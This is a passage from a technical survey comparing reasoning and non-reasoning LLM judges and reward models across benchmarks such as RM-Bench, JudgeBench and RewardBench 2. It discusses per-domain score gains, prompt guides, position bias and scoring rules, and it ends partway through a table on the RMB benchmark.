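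The prompts also differ. Only the instruction-tuned judges get RM-R1's detailed instructions on rubrics and solutions. The distilled judges get a short prompt to compare the answers and give a verdict in a set format. Their lower Chat scores might be partly due to the missing rubric.

The 7B pair is also weaker evidence than the larger pairs, because DeepSeek lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, as the base of its 7B distilled model. The 14B and 32B versions have general-purpose bases. This difference could explain why scores at 7B rise sharply on Math, barely improve on Code and fall on Safety.

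Yue and colleagues reran the 7B pair in 2026 with one shared prompt. Their test covered only 79 of the Chat prompts. The distilled judge's advantage grew to 23 points on Math (81.6% against 58.6%) and stayed at 1.6 points on Code. It now led on Chat, with 67.1% against 61.7%, and its loss on Safety shrank to half a point.

The shared prompt seems to have hurt the instruction-tuned judge, which scored 12 points lower on Safety and 8 lower on Math than in the original results. Neither comparison is quite fair, then, but the reasoning judge leads on Math in both. On Chat, the direction of the effect differs between the two comparisons. The reasoning judge's small losses there in the original table could be chance, given so few prompts, although the instruction-tuned judge also leads at 32B on the preference suite RMB.

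Chen and colleagues' verdict-only control gives a cleaner estimate, but without a breakdown by domain. At 32B, the control scored 75.4% on RM-Bench and the instruction-tuned RM-R1 judge scored 79.1%. This 3.7-point difference is much larger than the half-point difference on RewardBench. When both versions learned from only the 9,000 or so examples used for distillation, the reasoning version scored 76.3% and the verdict-only version 74.8%. If the whole 3.7 points came from Math and Code, the gain would be about seven points on each.

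A judge that reasons before giving a verdict can still score poorly in these domains. In Chen and colleagues' results, JudgeLRM, another reasoning judge, scored 59.9% on Math and 51.9% on Code, below GPT-4o's 67.5% and 63.6%.

### Results from 2026

Judges may not need to reason about every pair. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a 32B judge that writes out its reasoning only when an internal measure indicates uncertainty. It averaged 79.2% on RM-Bench, with 80.0% on Math and 70.7% on Hard. The instruction-tuned RM-R1 judge of the same size, which reasons about every pair, scored 79.1%, 80.2% and 70.4%. The newer judge also uses a scorer to select its better lines of reasoning, so the similar results don't prove that a judge can skip reasoning on some pairs without losing accuracy.

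For a comparison with reasoning on and off, Yue and colleagues provide results for Qwen3-8B, with a short judging guide for each domain in both modes:

| Qwen3-8B with guides | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 74.4 | 82.4 | 60.0 | 92.6 |
| Reasoning on | 77.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 91.8 |
| Gain | +2.8 | +12.6 | +16.2 | −0.8 |

The pattern is the same as before, except that the gain is larger on Code than on Math. The two modes used different guides because each guide was developed from the judge's own earlier verdicts. Yue and colleagues also report scores for the reasoning mode without a guide, which are within 0.6 points of the standard judge's in every domain. Reasoning raised the same model's score on RewardBench's Reasoning split by 14 points, so the small differences here are most likely due to a mistake in the run without a guide or in the table.

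Newer models do much better with reasoning off. The table compares the best RM-R1 judge with four of these models, which Yue and colleagues tested without guides.

| Judge | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, distilled start (reasoning) | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (standard) | 64.8 | 78.3 | 69.8 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (standard) | 75.0 | 78.3 | 72.1 | 92.6 |
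| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (standard) | 77.8 | 89.7 | 80.9 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (standard) | 76.9 | 93.6 | 81.5 | 94.9 |

Qwen3.5-27B beats the RM-R1 judge on every domain except Safety, where it trails by half a point. On Math, it is only about six points short of a perfect score, so a reasoning mode could not repeat the gains of 12 to 17 points in the older comparisons. The Math score may be this high partly because a model with its reasoning mode off can still write some working before its verdict.

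Simple guides also raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores while its reasoning was still off, from 78.3% to 91.7% on Math and from 72.1% to 83.3% on Code. The guide for Chat added only three points.

Both of the newer Qwen models are now weakest on Chat, where they still get more than a fifth of comparisons wrong. Most of the room for improvement on RM-Bench is therefore in Chat and Code, and the evidence that reasoning helps is good only for Code.

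## JudgeBench: four categories with objectively correct answers

The RM-Bench results suggest that reasoning helps a judge when it can work out the better answer from the text alone, but not when it lacks a necessary fact. JudgeBench allows a more direct test. Every label comes from an answer key or a set of program tests, so all four categories are verifiable. Its Knowledge questions often depend on facts the judge must already know, while its Reasoning, Math and Coding questions mostly supply the information the judge needs.

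### How the pairs are made

Tan and colleagues took difficult questions from existing tests, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and graded the answers automatically. They dropped any question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, then paired a right answer with a wrong one for each remaining question.

Automatic marking can fail for trivial reasons. GPT-4o had to answer multiple-choice questions by repeating the letter of its choice five times. In one case it chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", which the check did not recognise. A pair that treated this answer as wrong would have tested whether the judge notices typos. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers too, and discarded any answer on which the two methods disagreed.

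The same model writes both answers in a pair, so they have a similar tone, layout and length. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561. A judge therefore can't raise its score by preferring longer answers, recognising a stronger model's style or favouring its own writing.

Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make a second set.

| Category | Source of the questions | GPT-4o pairs | Claude pairs | Total |
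|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, college-level exam questions in 14 subjects | 154 | 154 | 308 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench, including logic puzzles | 98 | 51 | 149 |
| Math | LiveBench, competition problems | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming-contest problems | 42 | 31 | 73 |
| All | | 350 | 270 | 620 |

The Knowledge set has 11 pairs per subject from each model. The subjects include mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as law and history, so some questions require calculation.

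The scores below are for the 350 GPT-4o pairs unless stated otherwise. The official overall score weights every pair equally, so Knowledge makes up 44% of it. In Coding, one pair is worth 2.4 points, so small differences there mean little. The Claude pairs seem harder. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on them and 56.6% on its own pairs, even though its own pairs come from questions that are difficult for it.

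### Standard judges and the first reasoning models

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when it had to name the better answer without explaining its choice. That is about twice the score expected from guessing, which is about 25% under the benchmark's strict scoring rule, although Tan and colleagues described the result as no better than guessing.

The main comparison uses a more demanding prompt, which instructs the judge to write its own answer first and then check both responses against it. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored 6 to 9 points higher on Knowledge, Reasoning and Math, but judged one fewer pair correctly on Coding. The standard judges in the next table therefore already work through the problems to some extent, so the comparison probably understates the gain from reasoning over giving a verdict alone. OpenAI is the only developer in the table with both standard and reasoning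 models.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (standard) | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (standard) | 48.1 | 43.9 | 69.6 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 58.4 | 62.2 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
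| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |

High-effort o3-mini's score of 80.9% was still the highest on the JudgeBench leaderboard on 24 September 2025, according to *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training reward models from written human feedback.

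### Does Knowledge gain less?

The answer is unclear when gains are measured in points. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, scores rose by about 26 points on both Reasoning and Coding and by 15.6 on Knowledge. Math was the exception, with a gain of only 10.7 points.

GPT-4o already scored 75% on Math, however, so it had fewer mistakes left to fix. Dividing the gain by the standard judge's error rate allows for this:

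share of errors removed = gain / (100 − standard judge's accuracy)

For o1-preview, this gives 10.7 / 25 = 43% on Math and 15.6 / 49.4 = 32% on Knowledge. The same calculation for two other comparisons also puts Knowledge last.

| Comparison | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 32% | 56% | 43% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini to o1-mini | 20% | 33% | 41% | 61% |
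| o3-mini, low to high effort | 12% | 67% | 22% | 100% |

The o3-mini row is the clearest evidence because only the amount of reasoning changes. With more effort, its errors fell from 57 to 50 on Knowledge, from 30 to 10 on Reasoning, from 9 to 7 on Math and from 7 to 0 on Coding. At medium effort, it judged one fewer Knowledge pair correctly than at low effort. Zhang and colleagues likewise found the largest gains in mathematics and coding with their Qwen3 models.

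As on RM-Bench, reasoning does not always help much, even when the labels can be checked. DeepSeek-R1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, by 29 points on Coding but lost to it by three points on Knowledge.

### What the judges could already solve

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues helps explain why Coding gains so much. They asked four standard models to answer the questions themselves, then compared each model's accuracy as a solver with its accuracy as a judge. Each cell gives the solver accuracy first.

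| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 54.1 | 58.9 → 75.0 | 73.8 → 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 → 62.3 | 62.2 → 66.3 | 60.7 → 66.1 | 88.1 → 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 48.1 → 55.8 | 67.9 → 54.1 | 63.3 → 69.6 | 66.7 → 50.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 33.1 → 49.4 | 42.9 → 42.9 | 37.5 → 64.3 | 64.3 → 26.2 |

On Coding, every model solved far more problems than it judged correctly. These standard judges weren't using all their programming ability, and a long chain of reasoning gives a judge the chance to use it. On Knowledge, GPT-4o and Claude judged about as well as they solved, so they had little unused ability. On Math, all four models were already better at judging than solving, perhaps because it is easier to spot an error in a written solution than to avoid making one.

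The two accuracies have different chance levels, so a gap of a few points means little. The Coding gaps, at 14 to 38 points, are too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

### Reward models trained on the same data

Scalar reward models had particular trouble with Coding. Tan and colleagues tested five, and four of them scored exactly 50% in that category. Guessing would give a scalar model the same score, because its verdict can't change with the order of the responses.

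*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a dataset of human preference labels, reports results for scalar and reasoning reward models trained on the same data. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reasoning models started from a related 49-billion-parameter reasoning model, after an attempt to train them from the standard Llama model failed. *RLBFF* has a similar pair, with a scalar model built on the same 70B Llama and a reasoning model built on Qwen3-32B. Each cell below shows the reasoning model's lead over the scalar model in points.

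| Training data | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, all parts | +8.4 | +4.1 | +5.4 | +4.8 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | −3.3 | −5.1 | +1.8 | +19.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | −1.3 | +3.1 | +5.4 | +14.3 |
| HelpSteer2, an older collection | −3.3 | +7.1 | −1.7 | +26.2 |
| *RLBFF* | +0.6 | +11.2 | +3.6 | +9.5 |

The first row is the exception, because Knowledge gained more than any other category. With the training sets in the other four rows, Knowledge gained almost nothing or fell, while Coding rose by 9.5 to 26 points.

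The models in these comparisons also differ in their starting model. The reasoning models are smaller, with 49 and 32 billion parameters compared with 70 billion, and a smaller model may have learned fewer facts. That could hide a benefit of reasoning in the Knowledge category.

The training data inflates some of the Coding gains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* told its annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas JudgeBench rewards only programs that pass their tests. A scalar model trained on only the code part of that data scored 54.8% on Coding. *RLBFF*'s scalar model scored 81.0%, so the reasoning model's lead over it was smaller.

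### Results that point the other way

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) lists a reasoning judge, GRAM-R², with nearly the reverse profile. It scored 90.9% on Knowledge but only 61.9% on Coding. It was trained on more than a million preference and reasoning examples, some from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which may have taught it many of the facts it needed. The 32B judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* also did better on Knowledge (79.9%) than on Coding (65.0%). So reasoning judges are not inherently weak on Knowledge, and training data can matter more than the category.

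These scores may be unreliable, however. The table takes them from earlier work, which also gives the distilled 32B RM-R1 judge 76.0% on Knowledge and 78.8% on the whole benchmark. *RLBFF* ran that judge itself and got 56.5% and 66.0%. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the category scores of the much smaller 7B version average about 68% overall, which would put it ahead of *RLBFF*'s 32B result.

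How papers treat answer order may explain part of the disagreement. *RLBFF* counted a judgment as correct only if the verdict was right in both orders. RewardAnything-8B, another reasoning judge, scored 77.1% with the correct answer first and 65.1% with it second, but only 62.6% when both verdicts had to be right, which is below every scalar model in *RLBFF*'s comparison. This strict rule is still in use, for example in *Judging the Justification* (2026), but scores from different papers can be safely compared only when the papers state the same rule.

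*J1* (2025), a study of training judges to reason, found that training Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers did not improve their overall JudgeBench scores. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 48.6%, and a Llama-70B model trained on R1's answers scored 46.0%. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 32.3% and 30.5%. On RM-Bench, however, the R1-trained models beat the standard ones by 11 and 15 points.

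Position bias is again a plausible cause, because *J1* used the strict rule for JudgeBench but a single random order for RM-Bench. The paper's 8B judge scored 42.0% when it compared two answers directly, while a version trained to score them one at a time scored 57.7%. At 70B, both versions scored 60.0%. The distilled models may also have gained on Coding and lost more on Knowledge, but this can't be checked without their category scores.

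The way a judge reasons also affects its Knowledge score. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* trained two Qwen3 judges that reason before giving a verdict, each in two versions. One version was rewarded for a correct verdict alone, while the other also had to give reasons that matched those of human annotators. The second version scored 11 points higher on Knowledge at 14 billion parameters (66.9% against 55.8%) and 8 points higher at 30 billion (73.4% against 65.6%).

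Rewarding only the verdict seems to have made the judges compare answers less carefully. In one analysis, the share of stated reasons in which they praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after. Rewarding the reasons as well cut that share to almost zero. So some Knowledge errors come from poor checking rather than missing facts, and better reasoning can fix those errors. Knowledge was still the lowest-scoring category for all four judges.

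### Newer judges on all 620 pairs

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on both sets of pairs: two openly available gpt-oss reasoning models from OpenAI and two Qwen3.5 models. The figures below combine the paper's published results for the two sets, with each judge scoring answers from 1 to 10.

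| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 63 | 76 | 77 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67 | 87 | 83 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79 | 93 | 89 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83 | 95 | 90 | 86 |

The experiment has no comparison with reasoning off, so it shows which categories remain difficult but not what reasoning adds. Three of the four judges score lowest on Knowledge, while Qwen3.5-9B scores lowest on Coding. A more structured procedure, in which the judge chooses and weights criteria before scoring, raised Qwen3.5-9B's result on the GPT-4o Coding pairs from 33 to 41 out of 42. Its weakness there apparently came from how it judged rather than from an inability to follow the programs.

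Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 83% on Knowledge also shows that faulty answer keys can't be the main reason the older judges scored in the 50s and 60s.

Scores for individual subjects suggest that the Knowledge category mixes questions that test recall with questions that require calculation. Of 22 pairs in each subject, gpt-oss-120b judged 17 correctly in computer science, 12 in biology, 11 in law and 9 in psychology. This fits the idea that reasoning judges do best where they can work the answer out. Engineering fits less well, since it involves plenty of calculation and the same judge got only 14 pairs right. There are too few pairs per subject to settle the question, but the differences are a reason to test recall and calculation separately instead of combining them in a single Knowledge score.

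## RewardBench 2: factuality, exact instructions, mathematics, safety and focus

RewardBench 2 separates recall from calculation better than JudgeBench does, because it tests factual errors and mathematics in different domains. Another domain tests exact instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off mostly show a gain there, contrary to the usual summary that reasoning should do little for a judge on instruction following. The size of the gain varies a lot from test to test.

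### One good answer among four

Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them come from real conversations with AI models and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
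| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | They break an exact rule in the prompt | A program that checks the rule |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result | A majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | They help with a request that a model should refuse | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The altered prompt that produced them |
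| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are right | Manual checks |

For Precise Instruction Following, the researchers added a rule to ordinary prompts and took all four answers to each prompt from the same model so that they would be similar in quality. They left out rules that tend to ruin an answer, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

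The bad answers in the Focus domain are made in the same way as those in the LLMBar pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the bad answers instead discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, its environmental damage and American public opinion. The researchers checked this method by hand but did not check every item it produced.

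People checked every item in the Math category because a vote can select a wrong answer and software can misread a correct one. One question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The incorrect answers are that it is obtuse, and one includes the false claim that 80° is greater than 90°.

The Factuality labels are weaker. GPT-4o labeled answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. If both models missed the same error, a judge that catches it is marked wrong.

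Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and has its own scoring rule. A judge does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This partly measures how a judge spaces its scores, so most comparisons of LLM judges, including the tables below, leave Ties out.

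The format also affects the size of a gain. To get an item right, a judge must prefer the good answer to each of three bad ones. If it did so with probability *p* each time, and the three comparisons were independent, then

accuracy on sets of four = *p*³

A judge that is right on 90% of pairs would score 73% on RewardBench 2, where the good answer must win three comparisons. One that is right on 95% would score 86%, so a five-point improvement on pairs becomes 13 points. The real effect is somewhat smaller because all three comparisons involve the same good answer. Even so, a ten-point gain on RewardBench 2 is less impressive than the same gain on JudgeBench.

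### The 2025 leaderboard

The scores Malik and colleagues published in 2025 are out of date, but people still cite them as evidence about reasoning. The table compares a reasoning model, a standard model and the scalar reward model with the highest overall score. The GPT-4.1 figures are published results reprinted in *VERA* (2026), a paper on training judges.

| Judge | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety | Focus |
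|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |

Gemini beats the Skywork model only on Math. The Skywork model learned to rate answers from a large collection of preferences, while Gemini is a general-purpose model with a judging prompt, so this result doesn't show that reasoning helps only with mathematics.

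The training data could account for the whole gap on Focus. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on two collections of data. The best one trained on an earlier Skywork collection scored 93.7% on Focus, and the best one trained on the Tulu collection scored 71.3%. Neither is a reasoning model, yet the 22.4-point difference between them is larger than Gemini's 18-point deficit.

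On Precise Instruction Following, the Skywork model led Gemini by seven prompts out of 160. The Skywork model is also an outlier, since the best of the other leading models that the paper does not class as LLM judges scored 50.6% in this domain, well below Gemini.

GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison for Gemini, because both are general-purpose models that write out their judgments. Gemini leads by 25 points on Math, 22 on Precise Instruction Following and 7 on Focus. The two are about equal on Safety, and Gemini trails by 7 points on Factuality. The models come from different companies, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it provides no evidence that reasoning helps much less with exact instructions than with mathematics.

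GPT-4o helped to produce the Factuality labels, yet it scored only 56.8% as a judge in that domain. The benchmark's standard prompt for rating answers may be part of the reason. It lists helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail as criteria alongside accuracy, while the label depends on accuracy alone. A judge that follows the prompt might therefore prefer a deeper, more detailed answer despite one small error.

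### Reasoning and exact instructions

Standard judges often score not far above the 25% chance level on Precise Instruction Following, although a few lines of code could check whether an answer follows the instruction. To confirm that an answer never uses the letter "u", a judge has to check every word, which it can't do if it gives a quick verdict.

When Yue and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 46.7% on Precise Instruction Following and from 59.0% to 85.1% on Math. The gains were smaller on Focus (8.5 points) and Factuality (5.4 points), and Safety fell by 4.0 points. Their test used only 60 of the instruction-following prompts, so the gain there amounts to ten prompts, averaged over three runs. Accuracy on those prompts clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

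Judges trained specifically to reason do not share this advantage. In the same tests, the 32B judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 76.7% on Math but only 35.0% on Precise Instruction Following. Of the two 7B RM-R1 judges, the one that started from a distilled reasoning model did better on Math (61.5% against 44.6%) but worse on Precise Instruction Following (21.7% against 36.7%). That distilled model is based on a model specialized for mathematics, which may explain both differences.

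#### Checking one constraint at a time

Two other 2026 benchmarks also test judges on instruction following with reasoning on and off. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave judges one answer at a time with a list of the prompt's constraints. The judges said whether the answer met each constraint fully, partly or not at all. In one item, the user asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The answer has two sentences, but they include "near", "lone" and "tree".

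The benchmark has 653 constraints, with labels from human annotators. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Unstable verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 → 80.9 | 0.592 → 0.616 | 9.5 → 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 → 82.8 | 0.607 → 0.637 | 5.7 → 5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 → 84.8 | 0.585 → 0.603 | 2.9 → 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5 → 83.6 | 0.518 → 0.569 | 7.4 → 14.8 |

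Accuracy is a poor measure here because the answers fully meet 85% of the constraints. A judge that always output "yes" would score 85.0%, higher than seven of the eight results in the table.

Macro-F1 is more informative. For each of the three labels, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of the true cases that it finds):

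F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare failures count as much as the common successes. The judge that always outputs "yes" would score only 0.31. Reasoning raised macro-F1 slightly for all four models, by 0.02 to 0.05.

The last column gives the share of constraints on which the judge's verdict changed at least once in five repeated runs. Reasoning made three of the four judges less stable. In contrast, Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning made verdicts on RewardBench more consistent when the answers swapped places. A judge can become less sensitive to the order of the answers and still vary more from run to run.

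#### Ranking several answers

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had judges rank about seven answers to each of 842 prompts. The labels come from human annotators, or from checking programs where the source benchmark provided them. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more.

The score is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking, around 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. In one version of the task, the judge marks each answer against a supplied checklist of constraints, and in the other it compares whole answers in pairs.

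| Judge | Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | With a checklist | 0.284 | 0.422 |
| GLM-4.6 | Whole answers | 0.253 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-32B | With a checklist | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole answers | 0.106 | 0.129 |

If no answers tie, a judge with correlation τ orders (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly. By that rough conversion, reasoning raises the share of correctly ordered pairs by about seven percentage points for GLM-4.6 with a checklist, and by one or two points in the other three cases. For whole answers, a majority vote over five reasoned verdicts added more than reasoning had, raising GLM-4.6 from 0.270 to 0.302 and Qwen3-32B from 0.129 to 0.165.

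The specialised reasoning judges again did badly. On whole answers, the 32B judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 0.072 and the distilled 32B RM-R1 judge scored 0.052, both below Qwen3-32B with reasoning off. The Skywork model that led on Precise Instruction Following scored only 0.133, so its skill there doesn't carry over to a wider range of instructions.

Reasoning therefore improved the judging of instruction following by a large margin for Qwen3-8B on Precise Instruction Following, but only slightly in most of the other tests. The types of constraint may explain this difference. A program can check every rule in that RewardBench 2 domain, so a judge can work through each one mechanically. In *MCJudgeBench*, only about a quarter of the constraint labels concern particular words, counts or formats, and the rest involve matters such as content and tone. Wen and colleagues also include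 style and social situation, and found judges weaker on those than on numbers and formats. Longer reasoning may not help a judge decide whether a tone is friendly enough. Testing this explanation would require comparing results with reasoning on and off for each type of constraint.

### One sentence of criteria and eight scores

Cheaper techniques may provide some of the improvement that reasoning does. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested other ways to improve several models on RewardBench 2 with their reasoning switched off. The judge saw one answer at a time, wrote a short explanation and gave the answer a score from 1 to 10. An item counted as correct only if the good answer scored higher than each of the other three.

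One method added a sentence to the prompt for each domain. The Math sentence told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. The one for Precise Instruction Following told it to check every explicit constraint. The researchers fixed these sentences before they collected any data. Another method asked for eight scores per answer and averaged them. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

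| Method | Overall | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7 | 76.4 | 34.0 | 61.2 | 87.3 | 70.1 |
| One score, with criteria | 74.7 | 77.9 | 32.1 | 73.2 | 90.6 | 72.3 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 74.9 | 92.1 | 81.8 |
| Average of eight, with criteria | 83.6 | 89.1 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 93.2 | 82.8 |

A single sentence raised Math by 12.0 points, about half of what reasoning added for Qwen3-8B. Some of the math gain that studies attribute to reasoning could therefore come from simply getting the judge to check the working. The sentence had no clear effect on Precise Instruction Following, where a judge that knows a letter is forbidden still has to search the text for it. The score there fell by 1.9 points, well within the margin of error of about seven points.

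This contrast doesn't hold for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one score per answer, the same criteria lowered its Math accuracy from 75.3% to 68.1% and raised its Precise Instruction Following accuracy from 38.1% to 44.5%. With eight scores per answer, they lowered Math accuracy by almost 14 points. The effect of a short instruction evidently depends on the model, so the 12-point gain is a weak basis for conclusions about mathematics in general.

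Averaging was more dependable. It raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy by 9.8 points, at five times the cost, and helped in every domain. But much of the gain probably comes from how ties are counted. With only ten possible scores, GPT-5.4 produced a tie on 20.4% of items, and a tie always counted as wrong. Averaging eight scores cut the tie rate to 4.5%.

Malik and colleagues score ties more leniently in their own version of this rating task, giving half a point if the good answer ties for first with one other answer, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie. If every tie in the baseline were between the good answer and one bad one, half credit would add about ten points without any change in the judge. The true figure is lower because some ties involve only bad answers or more than two answers. The lack of ties may also explain why repeated verdicts added so little on RewardBench,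 where the judge chose between two answers instead of giving coarse scores.

Lail and Markham did not test higher reasoning effort. They point out that reasoning might make scores less noisy and so replace some of the averaging. If so, a reasoning judge would gain less from averaging eight scores than a standard judge does.

Their results still set a useful standard for reasoning judges. With eight averaged scores and no reasoning, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.2% on Math and 64.4% on Precise Instruction Following. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older reasoning model, scored 89.8% and 61.9% in 2025. A newer model with averaged scores can thus match Gemini in the two domains where Gemini most clearly beat GPT-4.1. Eight scores from Haiku cost only about 1.3 times as much as one from GPT-5.4.

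### Standard judges in 2026

Yue and colleagues tested several newer models with reasoning off, using a prompt that shows all four answers together. They also tested these models with short judging guides like those they wrote for RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Judge (reasoning off) | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47.7 | 42.2 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 79.2 |
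| … with guides | 60.5 | 62.2 | 83.1 | 88.5 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 88.6 |
| … with guides | 84.4 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 75.3 | 63.3 | 85.1 | 77.1 | 85.3 |
| … with guides | 80.7 | 78.3 | 85.9 | 95.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.9 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| … with guides | 82.4 | 75.6 | 92.0 | 98.2 | 93.8 |

The guides raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 31 points on Precise Instruction Following, where Lail and Markham's sentence had not helped GPT-5.4. The guides give the judge steps to follow, while the sentence only names a goal. The guides also benefited from using labelled benchmark prompts from the same domain.

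On Safety, the guides raised all four models' scores by 16 to 30 points, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on rose from 65.6% to 94.9%. Without the guides, turning reasoning on had slightly lowered that model's score. As on RewardBench, the judge mainly needs to know the policy behind the labels. It can also lose that knowledge through training. In *VERA*, further training a Qwen3-8B judge on general judgments and preferences, without a safety objective, cut its Safety accuracy from 81.4% to 50.4% while raising its scores in the other domains.

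Factuality scores also rose with guides, by 13 to 15 points for the two weaker models and by 5 or less for the two stronger ones. A guide can include an instruction to put accuracy ahead of detail and polish, but it cannot supply facts the judge lacks. The modest gain from reasoning is consistent with the results on JudgeBench's Knowledge questions, although RewardBench 2's Factuality labels are less certain.

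Without guides, Qwen3.5-27B misjudges 26% of the Precise Instruction Following items and 14% of the Math items. Reasoning therefore has more room to improve newer judges on exact instructions than on mathematics.

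## Human-preference and open-ended suites

Most of the labels discussed so far follow from a fact, a rule or a written policy. The usual summary is that reasoning should add little when labels record preference instead. In the closest test of this, training a 70-billion-parameter judge to reason raised its accuracy by 7 points on correctness but by less than half a point on human preference. However, some smaller judges also gained on preference, and two results on preference suites show large gains that are harder to explain.

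### RMB: helpfulness and harmlessness

RMB is a benchmark of 25,845 items in 49 scenarios. The better answer is the more helpful one in 37 scenarios and the less harmful one in the other 12. Both groups contain pairs of answers as well as larger sets from which the judge must pick the best answer. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four results, one for each group and format.

Chen and colleagues also tested the six RM-R1 judges from the RM-Bench comparison on RMB.

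| Judge | Helpfulness, sets | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, sets | Harmlessness, pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, instruction-tuned | 54.3 | 74.0 | 60.8 | 76.5 | 66.4 |
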